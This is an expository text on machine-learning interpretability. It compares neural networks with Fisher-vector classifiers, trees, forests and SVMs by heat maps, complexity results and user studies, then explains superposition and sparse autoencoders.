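Researchers can also compare a network with another kind of model by applying the same explanation method to both. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, applied relevance propagation to a deep network and to one of the best older methods for classifying photographs, which combines a Gaussian mixture with an SVM.

The older method first describes many small patches of a photograph by lists of numbers. It fits a Gaussian mixture to patches from the training photographs, so that each component represents a typical kind of patch. For a patch $l$ and component $k$, it then computes how much of the patch belongs to the component and how the patch deviates from the component's centre, for example

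$$\frac{r_k(l)}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\cdot\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the component's spread in each direction. Averaging these numbers over all patches and rescaling them gives one long list, the *Fisher vector*, and a linear SVM classifies it.

Bach and colleagues explained a prediction by dividing the SVM's score among the entries of the Fisher vector, then dividing each entry's share among the patches that contributed to it, and then spreading each patch's share evenly over its pixels. They checked the resulting heat maps by replacing the highest-ranked regions with noise. The score fell faster than when they replaced random regions.

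Both classifiers had to recognise 20 kinds of object in the test photographs from the 2007 PASCAL VOC competition. The table gives their average precision, which is 100 per cent if a classifier ranks every photograph that contains the object above every photograph that doesn't.

| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network | Fisher vector map highlights | Network map highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
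| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | a copyright tag | the horse |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | the water | the boat |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | wool and grass | the sheep's outline |
| All 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% | | |

The Fisher vector classifier and the network were almost equally accurate on horses. But many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in the bottom left corner, and the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on that corner. The average map over many horse photographs showed the same pattern. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag from a photograph, the Fisher vector map changed completely, while the network's hardly changed. For boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water below the boat, so it would probably do badly on a boat in a shed. It also generally gave more weight to the background than the network did, though not for bicycles, cars or motorbikes.

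*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) returned to the comparison. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people around it. The paper notes that the Fisher vector maps are also coarser than the network's because the method can assign credit only to whole patches.

The comparison is good evidence that a model's parts can be readable without revealing what the model relies on. Anyone could have inspected the centres of the mixture and the weights of the linear SVM, but it took a heat map to find the reliance on the tag, which the test scores had not revealed. The comparison also shows that a method developed for networks can expose a fault in another kind of model.

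The comparison is much weaker evidence that networks learn better reasons than other models. The Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the 2007 competition's training photographs. Bach and colleagues started with a network already trained on a much larger collection, then adjusted it using photographs from the 2012 competition. If copyright tags were less common in the 2012 horse photographs, relying on them would have helped the network less. The network also received images at a lower resolution, which makes small print harder to detect. Networks can rely on the background too, as Pomerleau's did when it steered by the roadside grass. Attributing the difference to the type of model would require training both on the same photographs at the same resolution.

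## Are networks provably harder to explain than other models?

A bank may want to tell a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to an approval. A computer can always find that change quickly for some model families, but for others, probably no method is fast on every model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this difference to compare model families in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. For a given question, they call one family more *computationally interpretable* than another if the question is provably easier to answer for the first family's models. The definition doesn't account for human understanding, but it allows proofs, whereas most rankings of model families rest on intuition.

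### Five questions about a loan

Suppose a model has three yes-or-no inputs and approves a loan when the applicant has a high income ($x_1=1$) and either a permanent job ($x_2=1$) or a guarantor ($x_3=1$). It therefore approves $(1,1,0)$, an applicant with a high income and a permanent job but no guarantor.

| Question | Answer for $(1,1,0)$ |
|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to flip the decision? | One (the income or the job) |
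| Does a given set of inputs fix the decision, whatever the others are? | Income alone does not; income and job together do |
| What is the smallest set that fixes it? | Income and job |
| If only some inputs are known, how many completions does the model approve? | Three of four, given a high income |
| What are the Shapley values? | 5/12 for income, 7/24 for the job, −1/12 for the guarantor |

The Shapley values are calculated as if all eight possible applicants were equally common. They add up to 5/8, the difference between the model's output of 1 and its average output of 3/8.

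Trying all eight applicants answers every one of these questions. With 100 inputs there would be about $10^{30}$ applicants, so it matters whether a cleverer method exists. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the problem:

| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| P | problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size |
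| NP | yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, such as a change that flips the decision |
| coNP | yes-or-no questions where a "no" has such a proof, such as one completion showing that a set does not fix the decision |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?", such as whether some set of ten inputs fixes the decision against every completion |
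| #P | problems of counting solutions |

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. The comparisons below assume, as most researchers do, that these classes differ, which would mean that no method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case.

### What the proofs found

Barceló and colleagues compared linear classifiers, rectifier networks, and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees but with branches that can rejoin. Bassan, Amir and colleagues did the same for forests and other combinations of models in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), building partly on work by Ordyniak and colleagues.

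| Question | Linear classifier | One tree | Forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set fix the decision? | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest flipping change | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Smallest fixing set | P | NP-complete | complete for the second level | complete for the second level |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
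| Shapley values of the decision | #P-hard | P | #P-hard | #P-hard |

For a single decision tree, it is easy to find the fewest input changes that would flip the answer. An algorithm can go through the leaves that give the opposite answer, count how many inputs would have to change to reach each one, and take the lowest count. A tree with 1,024 leaves needs at most 1,024 counts.

Linear classifiers are easy for a different reason. Ranking the inputs by how strongly they support a decision shows both which to change first to flip it and which to keep first to guarantee it. The loan rule is a linear classifier, because it amounts to $2x_1+x_2+x_3\ge 3$. Income supports the approval of $(1,1,0)$ most strongly, so it is the best input to change first for a flip and the best to keep first for a guarantee.

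Counting is harder for a linear classifier, because it requires finding how many selections of numbers add up to at least a given total. A computer can still approximate the count well, and can find it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. For networks, even approximating the count well is intractable in the worst case.

Networks are hard to explain because they can contain logical formulas. The rectifier $\max(0,\,1-x)$ computes "not $x$", and $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Someone can therefore build a difficult logical puzzle into a network of moderate size, and a method that quickly found the smallest input change that flips the output of any network would also solve the puzzle quickly.

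These results agree with the usual view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, but they don't settle which of those two is easier to interpret. Finding the smallest fixing set is easier for a linear classifier than for a tree, but counting is harder.

Depth makes no difference on this scale. The problems are already hard for networks with a few layers, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) that fixing-set problems stay hard even with one hidden layer. To detect an effect of depth, Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory that treats the number of changed inputs separately from the size of the model. A method whose running time grows steeply only with the number of changes may still be practical when that number is small.

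On this finer scale, they proved that changes that flip the output are easier to find for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The proof covers only networks whose weights have few digits, and it assumes that all the classes in a further series of complexity classes are different. It does not show that such changes are easier to find with 6 layers than with 12.

### Why forests are as hard as networks

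Forests and networks fall in the same class for every question in the table. Forests can also represent logical formulas. In the exclusive-or example, an input is positive if "$x_1$ and not $x_2$" or "$x_2$ and not $x_1$" holds. Two small trees can check one condition each, and a third can always vote "positive", so a majority votes "positive" exactly when one of the conditions holds. A formula with $m$ such conditions needs $m$ trees to check them and $m-1$ that always vote "positive".

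The trees in this construction can be tiny, and Bassan and colleagues proved that all five questions remain hard even when every tree in the forest has a limited size. Using fewer trees does help. To find the smallest flipping change, a computer can try every combination of one leaf from each tree, discard the contradictory ones, and check which of the rest change the vote. Three trees with 1,024 leaves each have about a billion combinations, while a hundred such trees have about $10^{301}$. For any fixed number of trees, the work grows only as a power of their size, and four of the five questions are in P. The fifth, finding the smallest fixing set, is NP-complete even for one tree.

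Linear classifiers lose their advantage much sooner when combined. Suppose one classifier checks that some chosen numbers add up to at least a target, another checks that they add up to at most the target, and the combined model requires both. The model answers "positive" only if the total equals the target, and deciding whether any selection of numbers does this is a well-known NP-complete problem. Two linear classifiers are therefore enough to make it hard to find a change to the input that flips the answer. The proof that it is hard to find the smallest set of input features that fixes the answer uses five.

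Combining networks adds no new difficulty, because one more layer can compute the vote, making the combination a single network. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones for computing explanations, but a person may well find ten short trees easier to read than one enormous tree.

On this scale, networks are also as hard on the first four questions as any model that runs quickly can be, though other families can be easier. Running the model once on a changed input shows whether the change flips the decision, so finding the smallest flipping change is in NP for every model that runs quickly. Similar reasoning applies to the other three questions.

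### Kernel SVMs and Gaussian mixtures

None of these papers gives hardness results for Gaussian-kernel SVMs or Gaussian mixtures. The most similar model they cover is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which also compares a new input with stored cases. According to *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025), the first three questions fall in the same complexity classes for this classifier as for networks when inputs are yes-or-no and three or more neighbours vote.

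For a nearest-neighbour model, how hard it is to explain a decision depends on how distance is measured. With continuous inputs and straight-line distance, finding the smallest change to the input that flips the decision takes polynomial time for any fixed number of neighbours. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences between inputs, the problem becomes NP-complete. The stored cases are equally readable under both measures, so their readability does not determine how hard it is to explain a decision in terms of the inputs.

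A short construction shows that Gaussian mixtures can also be as hard to explain as networks. It starts from a formula that is true when at least one of several conditions holds, like the one for exclusive-or, and gives the positive class one component for each condition. The component's centre has a 1 for each input that the condition requires to be 1, a 0 for each that it requires to be 0, and 0.5 for each that doesn't matter. Since 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, only a violated requirement lowers the component's density.

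The negative class has one component, centred on 0.5 in every dimension, which has the same density at every yes-or-no input. With narrow enough components and suitable weights, the classifier outputs "positive" exactly when at least one condition holds. The hardness proofs for forests use formulas of this form, so the proofs also apply to mixtures.

The formula of a Gaussian-kernel SVM can do the same, with a constant in place of the negative class. This construction uses hand-chosen parameters, and training on real data might never produce anything like it. But the published proofs for networks and forests have the same limitation.

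In practice, people who check kernel SVMs settle for bounds. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) calculates a range that is sure to contain every similarity score, then uses it to bound the SVM's output. If the output range lies entirely on one side of zero, none of the small input changes being tested can flip the decision. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

### Shapley values of a score

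The Shapley values discussed so far explain the final yes-or-no decision. Forests and networks do differ when Shapley values explain the numerical score behind that decision. For a forest's score, a computer can calculate them one tree at a time, as TreeSHAP does, in polynomial time if the inputs are independent.

This shortcut isn't available for networks. If a network outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, its Shapley values for any input add up to the output minus the average output, so a fast way to compute them would also be a fast way to compute the average. Multiplying the average by the number of possible inputs gives the number of inputs the network approves, which is #P-complete to count. Computing a forest's average score doesn't solve the counting problem, because the average doesn't determine how many inputs a majority of its trees approve.

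Gaussian-kernel SVMs resemble forests in this respect. The Gaussian similarity between two cases is a product with one factor per input. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) use this property in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*. They remove an input by replacing its factor with 1, which treats the new case as identical to every stored case on that input. For the exclusive-or SVM at $(0,1)$, this gives each input a Shapley value of one half, because the positive and negative stored points cancel when only one input is left.

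Their method's running time grows with the number of stored points times the square of the number of inputs. It could handle 1,000 inputs, while trying every subset could handle at most 20 inputs in 20 seconds. Their removal rule is unusual, but the product also makes the standard calculation fast when the inputs are independent, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages.

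Exact Shapley values of a score are provably harder to compute for networks than for forests or Gaussian-kernel SVMs. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) lists this computation as #P-complete for forests, but that classification does not apply to forests that average their trees.

### Easier networks and easier questions

*Additive Models Explained* mainly studies models that add up curves, one per input, where each curve can be a small neural network. If each input has only a few possible values, a computer can evaluate every curve at all of them and rank the inputs. It can then find, in polynomial time, the smallest set of inputs whose change would flip the output and the smallest set that, held fixed, guarantees the output. By this measure, such a network is easier to explain than an ordinary forest of decision trees. But like any sum of one-input curves, it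 can't express exclusive-or.

The advantage also depends on the inputs. If they are continuous, finding the highest or lowest point of a single network curve can be intractable, and finding the smallest change that flips the prediction becomes NP-complete again. With smooth polynomial curves, this second problem stays in P.

One can also relax the question by asking for inputs that preserve a decision with a probability of, say, at least 90 per cent. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) explains that this can be harder, because fixing an additional input can lower the probability. In the loan example, the chance of approval is 3/8 when nothing is known and falls to 1/4 once one learns that the applicant has no guarantor. A method that drops one input at a time can therefore stop at a set that still contains unnecessary inputs. Even for one decision tree, finding a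 set with no unnecessary inputs is NP-hard under this relaxed requirement, although it is in P if the set must guarantee the decision.

The difficulty disappears if the goal is a single set of inputs that preserves decisions well on average over a whole data set. Knowing more inputs can then never lower the average, so a computer can start with all inputs and repeatedly drop the one that matters least, as long as the average stays above 90 per cent. This takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including networks and forests. The result shows which inputs the model generally needs on those data, but a rejected applicant learns nothing about their own case from it.

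### Finding circuits inside networks

Researchers who study the inside of networks often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that can produce a given behaviour by itself. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding the smallest circuit is also hard. If the circuit has to reproduce the network's output on one input, the problem is NP-complete. If it has to do so on every input, the problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They also ruled out fast methods that always find a circuit close in size to the smallest one.

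They found a less ambitious goal that is easy to reach. A *quasi-minimal* circuit produces the right output and contains at least one unit without which it would fail. One can order the units and switch off more and more of them. The full network works and an empty one doesn't, so at some point switching off one more unit must make the circuit fail. Repeatedly halving the search range finds that unit in a few runs. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary units.

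Checking a circuit is a separate task from finding one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes work by Hadad and colleagues that uses network-verification software to certify that a given circuit remains faithful when the input changes slightly.

For a forest, the matching question about one input would be which few trees reproduce its decision. Any single tree that voted with the majority is enough, so the answer is easy to compute. But it explains very little, because it leaves out why the other trees agreed.

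### What the classes do not measure

All these results describe the worst case. A problem can be NP-complete because of a few contrived models, even if a good solver handles the models people actually train. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues tested this for nearest-neighbour classifiers that use a single neighbour. Even for NP-hard questions, they found explanations in under two minutes for data sets with hundreds of inputs and thousands of stored points. In one case, changing 13 of 784 pixels made the classifier label a handwritten 4 as a 9. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) likewise reports that a method for probabilistic explanations of decision trees works well in practice, although the problem is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues also consider whether trained networks might be easier to explain than the worst case, but their proofs do not settle the question.

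The classes also measure work relative to the size of the model, which can favour models that are needlessly large. Exclusive-or extends to inputs with any number of binary entries if we count an input as positive when an odd number of its entries are 1. With 30 entries, a decision tree needs $2^{30}$ leaves, or about a billion, because every path has to test every entry, while a network needs only 30 hidden rectifiers. A method that is fast relative to the size of the tree still has to search a billion leaves to find the smallest change that flips the output. A person who recognises the pattern in the network knows at once that changing any one entry will flip it.

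Barceló and colleagues point out that the result their definition gives depends on the chosen question, and that most other definitions refer to what people can understand. They do not present theirs as the right notion of interpretability. A computer can also quickly find an explanation that no person could use. Suppose a linear classifier takes a majority vote among 1,000,001 yes-or-no inputs, all equal to 1. Finding the smallest fixing set takes almost no work, but the set contains 500,001 inputs.

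## Do people find networks harder to understand?

Complexity classes measure a computer's work, so they cannot show which models people find hard to understand. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues asked people directly in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022). They trained five kinds of model on two medical problems: detecting heart disease from 13 measurements, using the records of 303 patients, and detecting tumours in 3,762 brain scans.

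They then recruited medical students online and kept 201 usable responses, 100 for the heart problem and 101 for the scans. Each student imagined being a physician who could not delegate the case. For each model, in random order, the student saw a graphic that explained particular predictions and rated the explanation from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). The students did not know how accurate the models were.

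| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Scans: accuracy | Scans: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The ratings fell into three groups, with the tree-based models at the top, linear regression and the SVM in the middle, and the network at the bottom. Wanner and the same three colleagues had found a similarly uneven pattern a year earlier with four data sets that covered both low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. On the heart data, the forest's ratings did not differ significantly from the single tree's, although Breiman had graded the two at opposite ends of his scale.

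The ratings had little to do with how useful a model was. Always answering "no tumour" would have been right on 55 per cent of the scans. The tree barely beat that and linear regression did worse, yet students rated both above the network, which was right about nine times out of ten.

### What the students were rating

Herm and colleagues showed students each model with only its built-in explanation, and they held that a deep network has none. The students therefore had no explanation of the network to rate, though a saliency map would have provided one. Any model presented this way would probably have scored about 2.

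The forest, by contrast, had an advantage, because Herm and colleagues did not show the students all of its trees. They suspect that this is why the students rated it about as highly as a single tree. A student who sees only a few of a hundred trees is in effect rating individual decision trees rather than the whole forest.

The SVM's rating is the hardest to interpret. Herm and colleagues group SVMs with linear regression as "coefficient-based" models and reason that any graphic of one model's coefficients would also suit the other. That is true of a linear SVM, but theirs had a Gaussian kernel, so its coefficients apply to stored patients rather than to measurements such as blood pressure. The article's main text does not specify which graphic the students saw for the SVM. The students rated the SVM and linear regression almost equally, as one would expect if the two graphics looked alike.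 Herm and colleagues suspect that some students did not understand either graphic.

A second experiment shows how much the display matters. This time 98 people rated only the brain-scan network, with different explanations.

| What people saw with the prediction | Median rating |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 |
| Areas that matter to the network in general | 3 |
| How changes to the scan would alter the prediction | 4 |
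| Areas that did not matter to this prediction | 5 |
| Areas that mattered to this prediction | 6 |
| Similar scans and their predictions | 6 |

The network was the same in every row, but its median rating ranged from 2 to 6, a difference as large as that between the network and the decision tree on the heart data. With its best explanations, the network also scored higher than any model had on the scans in the first experiment, though ratings from the two surveys are only roughly comparable.

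### Why ratings are not understanding

Herm and colleagues wanted to know which explanations people prefer, whether or not they are correct. A medical student will like an explanation that highlights the tumour even if the network relied on something else, and some saliency maps look convincing but depend very little on the network. Herm and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perception, not understanding. They assumed the two go together, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* (Herm, 2023) reports a correlation, with outliers, between how explainable and how comprehensible models were to users.

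An explanation that people find easy can mislead them more. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for a decision tree or a logistic regression. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one about something it left open. For example, an explanation giving the smallest change that would flip a decision leaves open which input matters most.

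People understood charts of feature importance and maps of the decision boundary best, but also over-interpreted them the most. Those who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. Both models in this study were of kinds usually called transparent, so people can make these mistakes even when the model is not a neural network.

### Running a model by hand

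A stricter test is whether people can work out what a model will do. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had made a full effort. Each participant got a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The models were trained on artificial data so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. The data had two, three or five inputs, and every model classified the test data perfectly.

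Participants saw the tree as a flow chart, the logistic regression as a worksheet of multiplications and additions, and the network as a similar worksheet for each of its units. They first ran the model on one input, then had to give the answer for a slightly different input. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
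|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

This is the best evidence that people find networks harder to understand. With the network, people did no better than guessing on the changed input. But on the original input, the difference between their results with the network and with the logistic regression was not statistically significant.

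The networks also required much more arithmetic. One network that Slack and colleagues print has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each (although their text describes only one hidden layer), so running it takes 18 multiplications. A logistic regression takes one multiplication per input, which is at most five in this study. Slack and colleagues counted the operations each model performed. As the count rose, participants' accuracy clearly fell for trees, but not for logistic regressions or networks. The counts for logistic regressions and networks did not overlap, so the results don't separate the effect of being a network from the effect of requiring more operations.

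Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, which led Slack and colleagues to suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. No participant saw a tree or a logistic regression that long. By their count, a tree would need about 33 tests in a row to reach 100 operations. Longer models may also slow people down before they cause more mistakes. In six studies by Lage and colleagues, which Slack and colleagues cite, 900 people took longer to use more complex sets of rules but did not make significantly more mistakes.

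The worksheets made the arithmetic harder than necessary. To finish a logistic regression, participants had to raise 2.7 to a power, divide, and check whether the result was above one half. The result is above one half exactly when the total before this step is above zero, so anyone who knew that could have just checked the total.

The printed network shows this even more clearly. Its inputs change from $(-85,-17)$ to $(-89,-17)$, and the question is whether its answer changes. In the second hidden layer, all three rectifiers are off. One has weights of zero, to the precision shown, so the inputs hardly affect it. The other two are off by margins of 85 and 221, and the change pushes them further below zero. The output therefore stays at −4.78 and the answer stays "no". One backward pass would have shown that the gradient at this point is zero, but participants got only a page of numbers,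 without gradients or training in how to read it.

A correct answer doesn't prove much understanding either. Running the small exclusive-or network takes six multiplications, and a careful person could do them all without noticing that the answer depends on whether the two inputs differ.

### Predictions by teachers and estate professionals

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested people on models for public policy. In one study, 168 people who worked in schools saw models that predicted which pupils would fail. In the other, 168 people who worked in real estate saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one "interpretable" model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one "black box", a random forest with or without SHAP charts. The results are therefore not direct evidence about neural networks.

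Participants predicted a model's output for one pupil or house and named the input that mattered most to the model overall. The difference in their performance between the forest and the interpretable models was not statistically significant on either task in either study. Participants found the interpretable models more confusing than the forest. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra detail of a tree diagram or a formula overloaded participants.

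The study could have missed a small difference, because each person did each task only once per model, leaving 160 answers on each side of a comparison. All participants also saw which inputs mattered most to the model overall, so even the forest without SHAP charts came with an explanation.

Teachers could also use what they already knew, since it is easy to guess that a model will flag a pupil with poor grades. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), such tests assume that people who predict a model's decisions better than chance must understand something about its rule, provided that they cannot rely on knowledge of the subject. Slack and colleagues met this condition by using artificial data, but Bell and colleagues did not. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also notes that predicting decisions is only one of several abilities that make up understanding.

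People were surprisingly bad at naming the decision tree's most important input. About 85 per cent of those who saw either the housing forest with SHAP charts or the linear regression correctly chose the house's grade. With the tree, 30 people chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and only 20 the grade. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the input at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions explained the model's feature importance. The exclusive-or tree, which tests $x_1$ first, could lead people to make the same mistake. Some of the errors arose because participants saw a single case but had to answer about the whole model.

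### One network, two kinds of explanation

A recent experiment kept the type of model fixed and changed only the explanation. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six attributes. They explained each network by fitting a simpler model to it. Of the 340 participants, some saw the weights of a linear model, some the rules of a decision tree, and some both. In 27,600 trials, participants predicted a network's answer or changed one attribute to try to reverse it.

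Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. This is as expected, since a list of weights cannot express interactions. People who had to predict without seeing the rules did worse, because the rules were harder to remember than to read. People also found it harder to reverse an answer than to predict one.

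Rawshan and colleagues also reviewed earlier comparisons of rules and weights and found that neither was consistently better. If the better explanation for one small network depends on the data and the task, a single interpretability score for a whole model family is unlikely to mean much.

### Family, size or display

To isolate the effect of the model family, a study would have to give people networks and other models of equal length with the same kind of explanation, and none of these studies did. The display is the best-supported cause of the differences in ratings, because Herm and colleagues changed it while keeping the network the same. Size is probably one reason people fail when they run networks by hand, but the direct evidence that size matters comes from trees. The model family may also have an effect, but none of these experiments demonstrates it.

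The model family could also matter indirectly, by limiting which displays can be exact. Slack and colleagues used tree diagrams that were the complete models, while Rawshan and colleagues showed people weights and rules that only approximated the networks.

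## Do a network's hidden layers make it more opaque or less?

A tree diagram can show a complete model because every step is a test on a named input. A neural network's hidden units have no names, and those of the exclusive-or network have plain meanings only because someone chose the weights by hand. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and people have to work out afterwards what each unit responds to.

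Hidden layers could make networks more opaque than other models, but they also give researchers far more intermediate results to examine than a kernel SVM or a random forest does.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

If each hidden unit responded to one recognisable thing, people could label the units one at a time. Some units in image networks do respond to one thing, such as curves. Many others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, like the GoogLeNet unit that responds to animal faces and car bodies. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

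In some layers, it doesn't make sense to label a single unit. Multiplying every word embedding in a language model by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights applied to the embeddings by $M^{-1}$, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same but changes what the numbers in the embeddings mean. A decision tree can't be transformed this way, because each of its tests refers to one particular input.

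Researchers therefore often look for meaning in *directions*, which are patterns of activity across many units. For example, taking the embedding of "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen". On this view, each *feature* (a property of the input that the network represents) has its own direction, and a layer's activity is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

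If a layer represented no more features than it has units, the features would be fairly easy to separate once their directions were known. Elhage and colleagues call it *superposition* when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units has to record whether a photograph contains a cat, a car or some text. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions can be spaced 120 degrees apart:

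$$w_{\text{cat}}=(1,\,0),\qquad w_{\text{car}}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad w_{\text{text}}=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The next layer reads a feature by taking the inner product of the two activities with that feature's direction. The inner product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. This −0.5 is *interference*, a signal from one feature in the reading of another. A rectifier removes this negative signal when only one feature is present.

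| In the photograph | Activities | Readings for cat, car, text | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for photographs with one feature. With two, the reading for each drops to half its proper value, and a photograph with all three looks the same as an empty one. If each feature independently appears in 5 per cent of photographs, only 0.7 per cent contain more than one, so the network gains a third feature with little loss of accuracy. But if each appears in half of them, half the photographs contain more than one and are misread.

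A researcher who watches only the first unit sees an activity of 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and text, so the unit seems to react to all three. By the measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), this layer holds 1.5 features per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues observed the same behaviour in small ReLU networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, they stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

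Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have an inner product of 0.31, which a rectifier lets through because it is positive. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the rectifier reduces the neighbours' readings to zero, but it also reduces the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes this reduction as the trade-off for filtering out interference.

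Large layers have room for far more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that a trained network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger network in which every feature has its own unit. They also said it was very unclear how far results from toy models carry over to real networks.

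If they do carry over, networks have a source of opacity that the other families mostly lack. A forest tests its inputs one at a time, and an SVM's kernel fixes its feature space in advance, so neither packs learned features into a small shared set of numbers. This opacity isn't simply a matter of size, since the layer in the example has only two units. Søgaard, who considers size the only source of inference-opacity, could reply that such a small layer is easy to read once someone knows the three directions. In a large network, the difficulty is finding the directions.

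### Extra places to look

Hidden units also make experiments possible. In the version of the exclusive-or network with $f=h_1-2h_2$, the input $(1,1)$ gives $h_1=2$ and $h_2=1$, so the output is 0. If a researcher holds $h_2$ at zero, the output at $(1,1)$ rises to 2 and the other three outputs stay the same. The output is now positive whenever at least one input is 1, which confirms that $h_2$ was responsible for the exception when both inputs are 1.

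Deleting the stored point $(1,1)$ from the exclusive-or SVM also turns it into a model of "at least one", but that works because the problem has only four cases. In an SVM with thousands of stored patients, no single part represents the idea "both symptoms are present", so a researcher cannot switch it off. In a network, one unit or direction may represent that idea, regardless of which training examples it was learned from.

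The essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* lists early successes with experiments and observations of this kind. Researchers at OpenAI found single units that respond to Pokémon and to Catholicism. Other researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and others redirected a maze-solving program by changing one activation. These successes are hand-picked, and the essay says that nobody has explained the vast majority of weights in large models.

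### Separating mixed features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to find the directions of features in superposition. Researchers first run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activities $x$ of one layer. They then train the autoencoder to convert each $x$ into a longer list of numbers $a$, and to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$a=\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

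Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $x$, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few entries of $a$ are above zero for any one input. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one candidate feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, and can check the name by strengthening or suppressing it in the original network.

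In the photograph example, an autoencoder with one hidden unit for each of the three directions converts $(1,0)$ into "cat: 1" and rebuilds it exactly. For a photograph with a cat and a car, it gives each a strength of 0.5 and rebuilds the activity at half its real size.

A fourth hidden unit with the direction $(0.5,0.87)$ would fix this error, but it would stand for "cat and car together". It could rebuild the activity with a strength of 1, while separate units for cat and car would need a total of 2, so the penalty on activity is lower with the compound unit. The "cat" unit can then stay inactive whenever there is also a car, which makes its name inaccurate.

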